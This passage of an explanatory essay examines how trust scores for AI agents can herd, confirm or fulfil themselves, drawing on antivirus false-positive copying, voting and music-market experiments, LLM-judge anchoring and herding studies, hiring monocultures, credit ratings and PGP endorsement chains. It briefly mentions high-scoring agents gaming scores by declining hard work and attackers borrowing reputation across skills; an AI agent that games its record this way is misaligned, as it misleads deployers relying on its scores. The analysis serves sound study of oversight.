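A more direct test is to publish a verdict known to be false and see who repeats it. The antivirus company Kaspersky did this in 2010 with VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many companies' scanners and shows all the results. According to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's own research blog, Securelist, the company's staff created 20 harmless files, set Kaspersky's scanner to flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 several times. Ten days later, as many as 14 other companies' scanners were flagging the same ten files.

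The post concedes that some of these detections probably came from overcautious scanners, not copying. It doesn't give a count for each file or say how many scanners flagged the ten files that Kaspersky had left alone. The count for those ten would have shown how often false alarms occur without a planted verdict. Kaspersky was also not a neutral observer of its competitors. But a German computer magazine had already run the same test with one file, and some months later more than 20 scanners were flagging it. *Automated false positives*, by Kaspersky's competitor Panda Security, mentions criticism of the experiment but agrees that copied false alarms were a problem across the industry.

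The companies had a reason to copy that was very similar to the one Scharfstein and Stein describe. Magazines ranked antivirus products on collections of up to a million files, far too many for anyone to examine, so testers classified many files by the majority verdict of the scanners. If most scanners flagged a harmless file, a company that correctly left it alone appeared to have missed a threat. Copying also left the companies open to sabotage. Kaspersky (2015) states that it was one of several companies that had false alarms in 2012 after an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal.

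Ten files are too few to measure the effect of a planted verdict precisely. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) used 101,281 comments on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each comment an artificial up vote, an artificial down vote or no vote. Because the assignment was random, the groups were equally good on average, so any later difference had to come from the planted vote.

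An artificial up vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up as well, and it raised final ratings by 25% on average. Viewers didn't add extra down votes to correct the artificial up votes, but they tended to correct artificial down votes, so those had no comparable lasting effect. The size of the effect depended on the topic and on whether a friend or an enemy had written the comment. The effect came partly from changed opinions and partly from more people voting.

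If trust scores behave similarly, undeserved praise for an agent should last longer than undeserved criticism. But anyone on the news site could read a comment in a few seconds and see that it didn't deserve its down vote, whereas a deployer that refuses an agent because of a low score gets no chance to see that the score was undeserved.

### Language models that see earlier verdicts

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing a previous score changes how language models grade text. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and had previously received a particular score. The researchers drew that earlier score at random from the range below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the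 largest drop, 0.71 points.

Lowering a score in response to an earlier one may be rational, because the models couldn't detect that the earlier score was random. But if a model treats the earlier score as evidence, a 1 should affect its score more than a 3.9 does. On one text, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the note was included, and the number in the note made almost no difference. On another text, the number did matter. The note also mentioned a revision and an attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole drop.

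The researchers also had GPT-4.1 recheck messages that an older classifier had sorted for compliance with a company's rules. Of 222 messages the classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% when it couldn't see the earlier label and 11% when it could. On 219 messages the classifier had got right, showing GPT-4.1 a false label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. Warning the model to ignore the label prevented this loss, but a similar warning didn't help with the numerical scores. Telling it to reason step by step didn't reliably help with either labels or scores.

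These models saw one earlier verdict and didn't pass on their own. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when verdicts accumulate. The researchers adapted a 2006 experiment called Music Lab, in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each language-model agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs the agents could also see how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and in half of those runs the most popular songs came first in the list. The researchers tested 13 models, using 168,480 agents in total. They measured each song's real appeal by its share of recommendations in a separate run without counts.

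In every model tested, showing the counts moved recommendations away from real appeal, and when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the other 690 agents' recommendations better than real appeal did. The final ranking therefore depended heavily on which agents happened to choose first.

The human listeners in Music Lab also herded, but they gradually recovered. In 15 of their 16 runs, popularity matched real appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. The language models did not improve consistently. The comparison is loose because people listened to real songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics. Each language-model run also used copies of a single model, and a song can't be correct in the way a customs declaration can.

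The amount of herding varied widely between models. Models that reason at length before answering herded less than the others, and GPT-5 herded about as much as people did when the list was sorted by popularity. Herding declined as scores on a general capability test rose, and Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible on simple tasks like this one. They are less confident about harder tasks or settings where agents can pressure one another.

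*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) seems to point the other way. In chains of agents that reviewed an application one after another, small models agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The paper attributes this to cascades, in which later agents adopt the first agent's decision. But as with the rating agencies, agreement alone doesn't establish copying. If the agents are instances of one model reading the same application, they may make the same error independently, much as Kohli's panel of judges did. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know what each agent decided when it worked alone.

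*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes an experiment closer to the original cascade model. It tested nine language models in three invented scenarios, giving each model a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, along with the accuracy of each. A weight of 1 means a model used a piece of evidence exactly as probability theory requires.

| Scenario | Accuracy of each clue or adviser | Weight on own clue | Weight on each adviser |
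|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |

When the evidence was 70% accurate, as in the customs tests above, the models relied more on their own clue than on an adviser, as the people in the laboratory did. They gave the advisers too much weight only when all the evidence was barely better than a coin toss. The paper concludes that uncertainty makes models conform, but the subject matter changed along with the accuracy, so the legal scenario could also be responsible. The models gave human and AI advisers the same weight. Unlike a deployer reading a registry, they didn't have to work out whether the advisers had copied each other, because the prompts stated how accurate each adviser would be when judging alone.

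Ratings can also dominate a decision when software has little other information. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 14 of the 17 models were 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it had a higher customer rating. None of these experiments used trust scores for AI agents. They make it plausible that a deployer's software would copy such scores, but how much it would copy them probably depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and how much other evidence the software has.

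### What breaks a cascade

Each deployer that joins a cascade makes it look stronger but adds no evidence. After two approvals have started a cascade, the probability that the customs agent is good is 75%, and it stays at 75% after a thousand more approvals. If someone then publishes a single test that the agent failed, the probability drops to 57%. The next deployer's own test then matters again, because a failure would lower the probability to 36% and lead the deployer to reject the agent.

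Occasional public evidence can therefore make a herd much more likely to be right. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often the herd is right over a sequence of 1,000 decisions when each private test is 75% accurate. Without public evidence, it is right 81% of the time. Publishing an average of one test result per 1,000 decisions raises this to 86%, and publishing ten raises it to 98%.

This works only if readers understand how little evidence the herd is based on. Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's study tended to overlook repetition. A deployer that makes the same mistake, and counts a thousand approvals as a thousand separate tests, will dismiss one failure as a fluke.

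More detailed verdicts can prevent a cascade from starting. The third deployer in the queue would approve the agent whatever its test showed, so later deployers learn nothing from its approval. If it published its estimate of the probability that the agent is good, it would write 57% after a failed test and 88% after a passed one, so later deployers could infer the result. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by In Ho Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one. A trust score out of 100 preserves more information than a badge, provided that deployers calculate it from their own tests and readers know the method. A registry that records only whether a deployer granted access would lose that information.

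Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that a wrong herd can't last forever if deployers occasionally obtain private evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier decisions. For example, a deployer that catches the customs agent forging an invoice will disregard other deployers' approvals. The herd lasts longer when such evidence is rare, and a deployer that has stopped checking won't find it.

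The order of decisions also matters. Suppose the first deployer's test is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70% accurate. The second deployer does best to copy the first, as does everyone after it, so the herd is wrong 29% of the time. If the first test is only 69% accurate, the second deployer does better to follow its own test when the two disagree, and the herd is wrong only about 20% of the time because later deployers have more than one test result to draw on. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed should ideally decide last, when they can overturn a mistaken herd, but that this order is unlikely to arise by itself because people with good information have the least reason to wait. In a registry, a respected auditor who scores an agent on its first day could similarly lead every later deployer to copy that score.

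A deployer that checks anyway and publishes the result supplies the public evidence that the herd lacks. But in the model, it spends resources on a test that wouldn't change its own best decision, and others get the benefit. It also has to show that it ran the test, because otherwise readers can't tell a confirming result from a copied verdict.

Another option is to hide the first several verdicts until all of them are in. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a group may do better this way. If eleven deployers tested the customs agent separately and then published together, a twelfth that followed the majority would be wrong 8% of the time instead of 25%. The drawback is that the first eleven would each be wrong 30% of the time, because they couldn't learn from one another.

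There is some evidence that hiding verdicts also matters when language models do the grading. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six models rate identical answers with and without six other responses in view. Seeing the responses changed the ratings, but in opposite directions for different models, so a deployer couldn't remove the influence afterwards by adjusting every rating by the same amount. It would have to collect the ratings before showing the models the other responses.

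## How can a score produce the evidence that confirms it?

A deployer that ignores other organizations' verdicts and looks only at an agent's track record can still misjudge the agent, because an earlier score may have shaped that record. A self-confirming score makes the record match the score without changing how good the agent is. A self-fulfilling score becomes correct by changing the agent's performance or whether it survives.

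A blind test can distinguish a self-confirming score from a self-fulfilling one. Suppose the customs agent has a score of 57, and a deployer that has never seen the score gives the agent 200 declarations and checks every one. If the agent gets 180 right (90%), the score was too low and was only confirming itself. If it gets 114 right (57%) because the low score drove customers away and its developer stopped updating its tariff tables, the score has fulfilled itself. Better measurement will correct the score only in the first case, because in the second the score has become accurate.

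### A low score and no second chance

Suppose deployers give every new agent five jobs and reject it if it succeeds at fewer than four. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets all five right with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.590, and exactly four right with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.328. It therefore passes 91.9% of the time and is rejected the other 8.1%.

If ten deployers each run their own test, the chance that all ten reject this agent is 0.081 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 78 billion. If one deployer runs the test and the other nine rely on its result, the chance stays at 8.1%. The table also includes a weak agent that succeeds half the time.

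| | Ten separate tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| All ten deployers reject the good agent | 1 in 78 billion | 8.1% |
| Average number that reject the good agent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| At least one deployer accepts the weak agent | 87% | 19% |
| Average number that accept the weak agent | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Test jobs needed | 50 | 5 |

Sharing the result doesn't make any single deployer's decision worse. It saves 45 test jobs, and it stops a weak agent from trying one deployer after another until it gets lucky. But all the mistakes now fall on the same agents. (The figure of 1 in 78 billion also assumes that the agent's failures are independent. If all ten deployers tested it on the same kind of difficult shipment, separate tests would protect it less.)

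A good agent that got three of its five jobs right has a score of 0.57 under the beta system, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The score is very uncertain, and another fifty jobs would probably move it close to 0.9, but nobody gives the agent those jobs. A weak agent that passes by luck does get work, and its failures will lower its score as long as somebody checks its work. Scores that are too low can therefore last longer than scores that are too high.

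Some formulas also penalize an agent just for having less work. Under Stone's SwarmScore, an agent with a perfect record gets 1,000 points if it completed 100 browser tasks and 50 payments in the last 90 days. If its work halves and it still makes no mistakes, its score drops to 500. The marketplace then holds back $600 of a $1,000 payment instead of $250, so the agent's owner has less cash to win the work back.

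### The same applicants, rejected everywhere

Employers have shared automated verdicts on people for longer than deployers have shared them on agents. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of one of its effects, which they call outcome homogenization:

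*H* = (share of individuals who fail everywhere) / (product of the separate failure rates).

A value of 1 means that individuals fail everywhere as often as they would if the decisions were independent. For two deployers sharing the five-job test, *H* is 0.081/0.081², or about 12. For ten deployers it is about six billion, although the same 8.1% of good agents fail everywhere in both cases. *H* therefore measures how far the outcome is from chance and is a poor guide to how many individuals are affected.

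In their experiments, models trained on the same data generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples. Overall error rates were almost identical, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Results were mixed for models adapted from one shared base model. In the image tests, models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

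*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics stored each applicant's results and reused them if the person applied within 330 days for another job it screened. It also used 42 of its models to screen for more than one employer. One session of games could therefore count against an applicant at several employers, much as the first deployer's five-job test does in the example.

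Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. The researchers also looked at an earlier experiment by others, which had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and found that independent decisions explained the pattern of rejections very well.

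The study doesn't show how many of those rejected applicants would have been good at the jobs, because the researchers didn't test whether the games predict performance. But in the simulation, at least one model would have recommended each of them if they had applied for every position.

Using different models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes a simulation of 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of that gap is probably justified, since good models should all give low ranks to applicants who don't fit the job.

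### Can a better shared score make decisions worse?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared ranking can make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than each firm's own. Sharing a trust score can therefore exclude a few good agents without improving decisions overall.

Suppose two deployers each need an agent for their exclusive use, and three are available, worth 100, 50 and 0. In random order, each deployer takes the agent it ranks highest among those left. It can rank them with its own test, which puts the best agent first 57% of the time, or with a shared score, which does so 60% of the time. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a deployer can expect an agent of the following value:

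| | The other deployer uses its own test | The other deployer uses the shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own test | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Uses the shared score | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each deployer does better by using the shared score, whatever the other does. Both therefore use it and expect 61.8, although each would expect 62.1 if both kept to their own tests. If the shared score ranks a worthless agent too high, the deployer that chooses second has no separate judgement of its own to help it avoid that agent.

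The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Other theorists, cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, argue that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more choice about where to work.

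The effect also depends on scarcity. A worker hired by one firm isn't available to the next, but a software agent can usually work for two deployers at once. For AI agents, excluding good candidates is probably the more serious problem.

### A high score and fewer recorded failures

Tomašev and colleagues describe a scheme they call graduated authority, in which agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. They point out that higher trust lowers the cost of monitoring, which is one of the main reasons to have trust scores. However, monitoring also supplies the evidence for the next score.

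Suppose a deployer runs two copies of the same customs agent, and each makes an error in 10% of its declarations. One copy has a lower score, so the deployer checks half of its work. The other has a higher score, so the deployer checks only 2%. After 1,000 declarations each, the records look like this:

| | Lower-scored copy | Higher-scored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual errors | 100 | 100 |
| Declarations checked | 500 | 20 |
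| Errors found | 50 | 2 |
| Success rate if unchecked work counts as correct | 95% | 99.8% |
| Success rate among checked work | 90% | 90% |

If the deployer counts unchecked work as correct and reserves light checks for agents scoring above 98%, both copies will tend to keep their scores. Their records seem to justify treating them differently, although they are the same program.

Dividing errors by the number of declarations checked removes this bias, provided the deployer chooses at random which ones to check. But with only 20 checks, there is a 12% chance that the deployer would find no errors. Readers also can't do the division if a registry lists reported incidents without the number of checks.

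The mix of tasks can have a similar effect. If the agent gets 98% of routine shipments right and 80% of hazardous ones, its overall success rate is 96% when a tenth of its work is hazardous and 89% when half of it is. An agent with a high score may have enough offers to turn down hazardous shipments, as in the gaming that Tomašev and colleagues warn about. But deployers might also reserve their hardest work for the agents with the best scores, which would lead to more failures and tend to lower those scores. A registry could reduce both distortions by reporting results separately for each type of task.

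### How long can a false score last?

The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested this by showing people false download counts for songs. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they set up an online music market in which 12,207 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. In two versions of the market, they let real download counts build up for 48 songs and then inverted the chart, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom with the lowest count and the least popular at the top with the highest.

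Most songs' false popularity became real over time, as later participants downloaded what seemed popular. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted chart didn't fulfil itself as a whole. A trust score could fulfil itself this way only if it measured how much work an agent gets. If the inverted chart were a measure of quality, it would be a case of self-confirmation, because the songs didn't change.

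Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and found more recovery than the original result might suggest. The inversion made the worse song look more popular in 20 of the 24 pairs of songs that swapped places, and the better song then regained ground in all 20. Among the second half of participants to arrive after the inversion, the song that fell from first place to last got more downloads than the song that replaced it, by 99 to 58 in one market and 75 to 74 in the other. The experiment ended while the better songs were still recovering.

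Van de Rijt's explanation is that a false lead shrinks whenever the next person is less likely to choose the inferior option than earlier people were. Suppose 15% of people would choose it without any influence, but 95% of the first group happened to choose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the crowd, 55% will choose it. If that group is as large as the first, the overall share falls to 75%, so 45% of the following group will choose it. In his own experiment, van de Rijt gave inferior options a false lead in seven choices and let the process run for longer. The better option eventually won every time.

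This recovery depends on people being able to try the unpopular option. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) found that popularity in the same music market affected which songs people sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. A good song near the bottom of the chart could recover because a few people still clicked on it. A deployer that automatically refuses every agent below a certain score gives low-scoring agents no such chance to recover. Recovery may also be slower when software chooses, since the language models that Hashemi and colleagues put in a similar market didn't consistently move back towards the better songs.

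Popularity can also affect what people produce. In an experiment reported in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), participants created new images by building on earlier ones. When they could see how popular the earlier images were, they made less disruptive changes, and the images took longer to improve. A trust score could likewise influence how developers build their next agents.

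### When two opposite scores are both correct

A score can also change how much money an agent earns, and so how well its developer can maintain it. The clearest theory of this feedback comes from the economics of credit ratings. Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, modelled a company whose interest payments rise when its rating falls. The company's income varies at random, and its owners keep paying until income falls so low that defaulting is better for them. The rating agency is unbiased and aims only to match its rating to the probability of default.

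A downgrade raises the company's interest payments, so its owners default at a higher level of income than they otherwise would. That makes default more likely, which justifies the downgrade. A good rating lowers the payments and makes default less likely, which justifies the rating.

Suppose a company has a 2% chance of default this year if it pays low interest and a 12% chance if it pays high interest. A rating agency gives a good rating when the chance is below 5%. A good rating brings low interest, and a bad one brings high interest. Either rating would then be correct, because the chance of default would be 2% after a good rating and 12% after a bad one. An agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other.

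Now suppose a small piece of bad news adds four percentage points to both figures. Even with low interest, the chance of default is 6%, so the company loses its good rating. Its interest then rises, which raises the chance of default to 16%, eight times what it was before the news. Financiers call this a credit cliff.

In one of Manso's numerical examples, bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the company's value. Expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the company's value under the harsher consistent rating and almost nothing under the more lenient one. Feedback doesn't always produce several consistent ratings, though. When Manso modeled income as a simpler random process that doesn't tend to return to a long-run average, there was only one consistent rating.

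An AI customs agent could have two correct scores for a similar reason. With a high score, it might earn enough for its developer to keep the tariff tables up to date, and get 95% of declarations right. With a low score, the updates might stop and its accuracy might fall to 80%. If deployers required 90%, they would be right to accept the agent in the first case and to reject it in the second. There seems to be no study of whether this happens to AI agents.

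The outcome also depends on how a reader combines several scores. In Manso's model, only the harshest outcome remains possible if interest depends on the lower of two agencies' ratings, and only the most lenient if it depends on the higher. Both rules are common in practice. Of 50 loan contracts in a check he cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and eight an average. By analogy, if enough deployers consulted three registries and acted on the lowest score to be cautious, one harsh registry could drive an agent out of business and so confirm its own low score.

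Manso's preferred solution is for the rated company to pay the agency a small fee for as long as the company survives, which gives the agency a reason to choose the lenient rating when a lenient and a harsh rating would both be accurate. He acknowledges that the fee could bias ratings and cites evidence that agencies gave large issuers of mortgage-backed securities unduly favourable ones. His ranking of the outcomes assumes that bankruptcy is the only loss. The case for leniency is weaker for AI agents, because an agent that survives on a lenient score could harm its clients.

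### Rating triggers and Enron

The model requires that a rating affect a company as well as describe it. In 1982, Moody's divided its grades more finely, so that a company rated A became an A1, A2 or A3. According to a study that Manso cites, the companies' borrowing costs moved in the direction of the new grades. This is some evidence that ratings affect companies, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of a rating from the effect of information, because investors also learned something new from the finer grades.

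*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* comes closer to isolating the effect of a rating itself. Agencies have traditionally been reluctant to rate a company above its government, so when they downgrade a government they often downgrade the country's strongest companies too, even if nothing about those companies has changed. The study found that these companies cut investment and borrowing more than similar companies whose ratings were already below the government's.

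Some contracts make the effect automatic. A rating trigger is a clause that raises a borrower's interest rate, or requires early repayment or extra collateral, if its rating falls below a set level. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of companies reported having such triggers.

The energy company Enron had several rating triggers, which are contract terms that add to a company's obligations if its credit rating falls. The rating agencies cut Enron to junk on 28 November 2001, and it filed for bankruptcy four days later. The downgrade added to its obligations just when it was least able to meet them. But Enron isn't clear evidence of a self-fulfilling rating, because it had hidden large debts and losses, and a more lenient rating might only have delayed its collapse.

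Afterwards, Standard & Poor's explained why it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." Manso objects that this makes ratings inaccurate, since a company with triggers is more fragile than an otherwise identical company without them. Standard & Poor's revised its view in 2004, though it still considered circularity a problem.

Moody's began to test whether companies could survive their own rating triggers. But in Manso's model, a company can fail this test and still deserve a good rating, because it would default only if the agency downgraded it. Downgrading it for failing the test would cause the default that the test was meant to guard against.

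Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent's access tokens should lapse as soon as its score drops, which is effectively a rating trigger. Losing access would interrupt the agent's current jobs, and clients might record those as failures, lowering the score again.

### Ways to break the loop

Deployers could give some low-scoring agents a second trial, which works better with a stricter pass mark. Suppose 1,000 good agents, which succeed 90% of the time, and 1,000 weak ones, which succeed half the time, take the five-job test. About 81 of the good agents and 812 of the weak ones would fail. If those agents took a second test with the same pass mark, 75 of the good ones would pass, but so would 152 of the weak ones. If the second test required five successes out of five, 48 good agents and 25 weak ones would pass.

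Most of these trials would go to weak agents, so deployers should run them on work that can't do much harm, such as old declarations with known answers. Retesting a random sample would save money and show roughly how many good agents the first test was rejecting, which deployers couldn't learn by retesting only agents that looked promising. There seems to be no direct test of random trials for AI agents. The closest support is van de Rijt's finding that good options recover when people can still choose them.

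For high-scoring agents, the remedy is a minimum rate of random checks that doesn't depend on the score. If the deployer in the earlier example checked 10% of the higher-scored copy's declarations instead of 2%, its estimate of the error rate would typically be off by three percentage points instead of nearly seven. The extra checks reduce the savings that graduated authority is supposed to provide, but without them the deployer would have little basis for continuing to trust the agent.

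The checker also has to be independent of the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested language models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would make the same mistake. A deployer could check every declaration and still record too few errors if the agent and the checker were built on similar models.

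Financial regulators have tried to limit the automatic consequences of a rating. The international banking rules called Basel II tied the capital that banks must hold to credit ratings, so a downgrade could force a bank to raise capital or sell assets. In 2010, after the 2008 crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act and a set of international principles aimed to reduce this reliance on ratings.

The evidence on whether such changes work is limited. In one case from 2009, American insurance regulators stopped using agency ratings to decide how much capital insurers needed to hold against mortgage-backed securities. The economists Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. The change seems to have reduced forced selling. But it also removed the capital buffer against unexpected losses on these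 securities, so insurers were less protected if the downgrades proved right.

Manso argues that investors will keep relying on ratings as long as they contain useful information, so some feedback will remain even if a rule based on ratings is removed. The same is likely true of trust scores. Deployers could still soften the effect of a lower score by reducing an agent's permissions in steps, or by responding to a sudden drop with a temporary suspension and a fresh test. The suspension would stop a compromised agent quickly, and the test would let a sound one show that the score was wrong.

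## Does trust carry over from one endorser to the next?

A deployer that can't test an agent itself may ask someone who has tested it. Suppose the freight company has worked with the same customs broker for years, and the broker vouches for the customs agent. The company might reason that because it trusts the broker and the broker trusts the agent, it should trust the agent too. If that inference were always valid, the company's customers could repeat it, and so could their customers. Thousands of organizations that had never seen the agent's work could then come to trust it because of one endorsement.

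*Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) objects that such a rule takes away A's control over its own risks. B can add to what A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A noticing. If the broker starts trusting a careless agent, the freight company takes on that risk too, without having decided to.

The inference can fail even when everyone is honest. *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an example in which Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always serviced his car superbly. Carol does such good work for Bob because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets worse service. Bob was right to trust Carol with his own car, and he told Alice the truth. Similarly, the developer of a customs agent could give a large, influential client closer attention than it gives other clients.

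Christianson also works through a formal proof of the inference to find where it fails. In the proof, Carol tells Alice something. Bob trusts Carol, so he would believe it if he heard it, and Alice trusts Bob's judgement, so she should believe it too. This wrongly assumes that Bob would understand the message as Alice does. In the counterexample, Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his back-up key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows this means Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice takes the message literally and so believes something false. A trust score can similarly mislead a new reader if only regular clients know that its publisher never gives less than 80.

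### When an endorsement is good evidence

Christianson's examples show that trust is not logically transitive. If A trusts B and B trusts C, it doesn't follow that A trusts C. B's endorsement can still be evidence about C if B is good at judging agents, judged C on the same kind of task, and formed its view independently and recently.

A broker that files flawless customs declarations may be a poor judge of other agents' work. The value of its endorsement depends on how often it endorses good and bad agents, not on how well it does its own customs work. Suppose half of all customs agents are good. If the broker endorses 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, an endorsed agent has a 90% chance of being good. If it instead endorses 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, the chance is 51%, barely above the 50% chance without an endorsement.

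The computer scientist Audun Jøsang built this distinction into his formal models of trust. He calls trust in someone's performance functional trust, and trust in their recommendations referral trust. In a valid chain, the last link is functional trust, every earlier link is referral trust, and all the links concern the same purpose. The freight company therefore needs a record of how the broker's past recommendations turned out, and few registries would contain one.

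A single overall score makes it easy to break the requirement that the task be the same. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a context. *TrustFlow* (2026) gives each agent a separate number for each topic and lets reputation pass between agents according to topic. An agent could then have a strong reputation in data science without gaining the same standing in medicine.

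Using an agent's record on related skills to help judge it on a new one is useful, because the agent may have only a few recorded runs on any one skill. But *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) warns that an attacker can exploit this by using a reputation earned on one skill to gain unearned trust on another. Giving more weight to related skills reduces the data a system needs but makes this attack easier.

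B also has to form its own view of the agent. If the broker merely looked up the agent's score of 91, its endorsement adds nothing to what the freight company has already read. The source matters less when the company can verify the information itself. For example, a customs office's signed receipt for an accepted declaration is equally good whoever forwards it. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* makes this point about records that an agent's environment verifies, and adds that the source matters again for subjective ratings, unverifiable peer assessments and reports from other organizations. Most scores that deployers exchange are of these kinds.

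Finally, an endorsement can go out of date. If the developer has replaced the agent's underlying model since the broker last used the agent, the broker is vouching for a version that is no longer in use.

### How trust decays along a chain

When an endorsement passes through several parties, every one of them has to be right. If each party is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, all *n* parties are right with probability *p*ⁿ. For five parties that are each right 90% of the time, this is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

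| Each link is right | 2 links | 3 links | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

How often the whole chain is right depends on whether the links fail independently. It would be right 90% of the time if the five links always failed together, for instance because all five parties used the same flawed test, but only 50% of the time if no two ever failed together.

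The chance that the agent is good is higher than 59%, because a broken chain can still endorse a good agent by luck. If 70% of agents are good and a broken chain picks agents no better than average, an agent endorsed through five links has a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.70 = 88% chance of being good, compared with 97% for one link. A distant endorsement is therefore evidence that an agent is good, but weaker evidence than a close one.

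Multiplying scores along a chain hides the difference between a poor agent and a little-known one. A score of 59 could describe an agent that succeeds 59% of the time, or an excellent agent that the reader knows only through a long chain. Jøsang's models separate these cases by splitting an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose the freight company's opinion of the broker as a judge is 0.9 belief and 0.1 uncertainty, and the broker's opinion of the agent is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. In one of Jøsang's formulas, the company multiplies the broker's three numbers by 0.9 and adds the remaining 0.1 to uncertainty. This gives 0.72 belief, 0.09 disbelief and 0.19 uncertainty. Each further link moves more of the total into uncertainty, so a long chain leaves the company unsure about the agent rather than suspicious of it. No agreed benchmark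 exists for choosing between such formulas, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general finding that uncertainty grows with each link.

Several separate chains can be more reliable together than any one alone. If three independent five-link chains all endorse the agent, the chance that all three are broken is 0.41³, or 7%. If they share the same first link, the chance rises to 14%.

### The PGP web of trust

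People have used chains of endorsements since the 1990s to establish who owns an encryption key. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for protecting email. Each PGP user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that decrypts it. An impostor could publish a key under someone else's name, so users sign one another's keys, often after meeting in person and checking a passport. As the Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* explains, signing a key vouches for its owner's identity.

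*Validating other keys on your public keyring*, a section of the GnuPG handbook, describes how a user, Alice, can rely on other people's signatures to validate keys. She rates each key owner's care in checking keys as unknown, none, marginal or full. By default, GnuPG treats a key as valid if Alice signed it, or if one fully trusted owner or three marginally trusted owners signed it. The path of signatures back to Alice's key can be at most five steps long.

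Three marginal signatures add little assurance if all the signers glanced at the same forged passport, and the same is true of other scores that share a source.

These rules are less transitive than the name "web of trust" suggests. GnuPG keeps Alice's ratings private and doesn't export them with her keys. If she trusts Blake to check keys, she can accept Chloe's key on his signature. But she doesn't inherit his opinion of Chloe as a checker, so she has to rate Chloe herself before Chloe's signatures count. A chain of five steps therefore works only if Alice has rated every signer in it.

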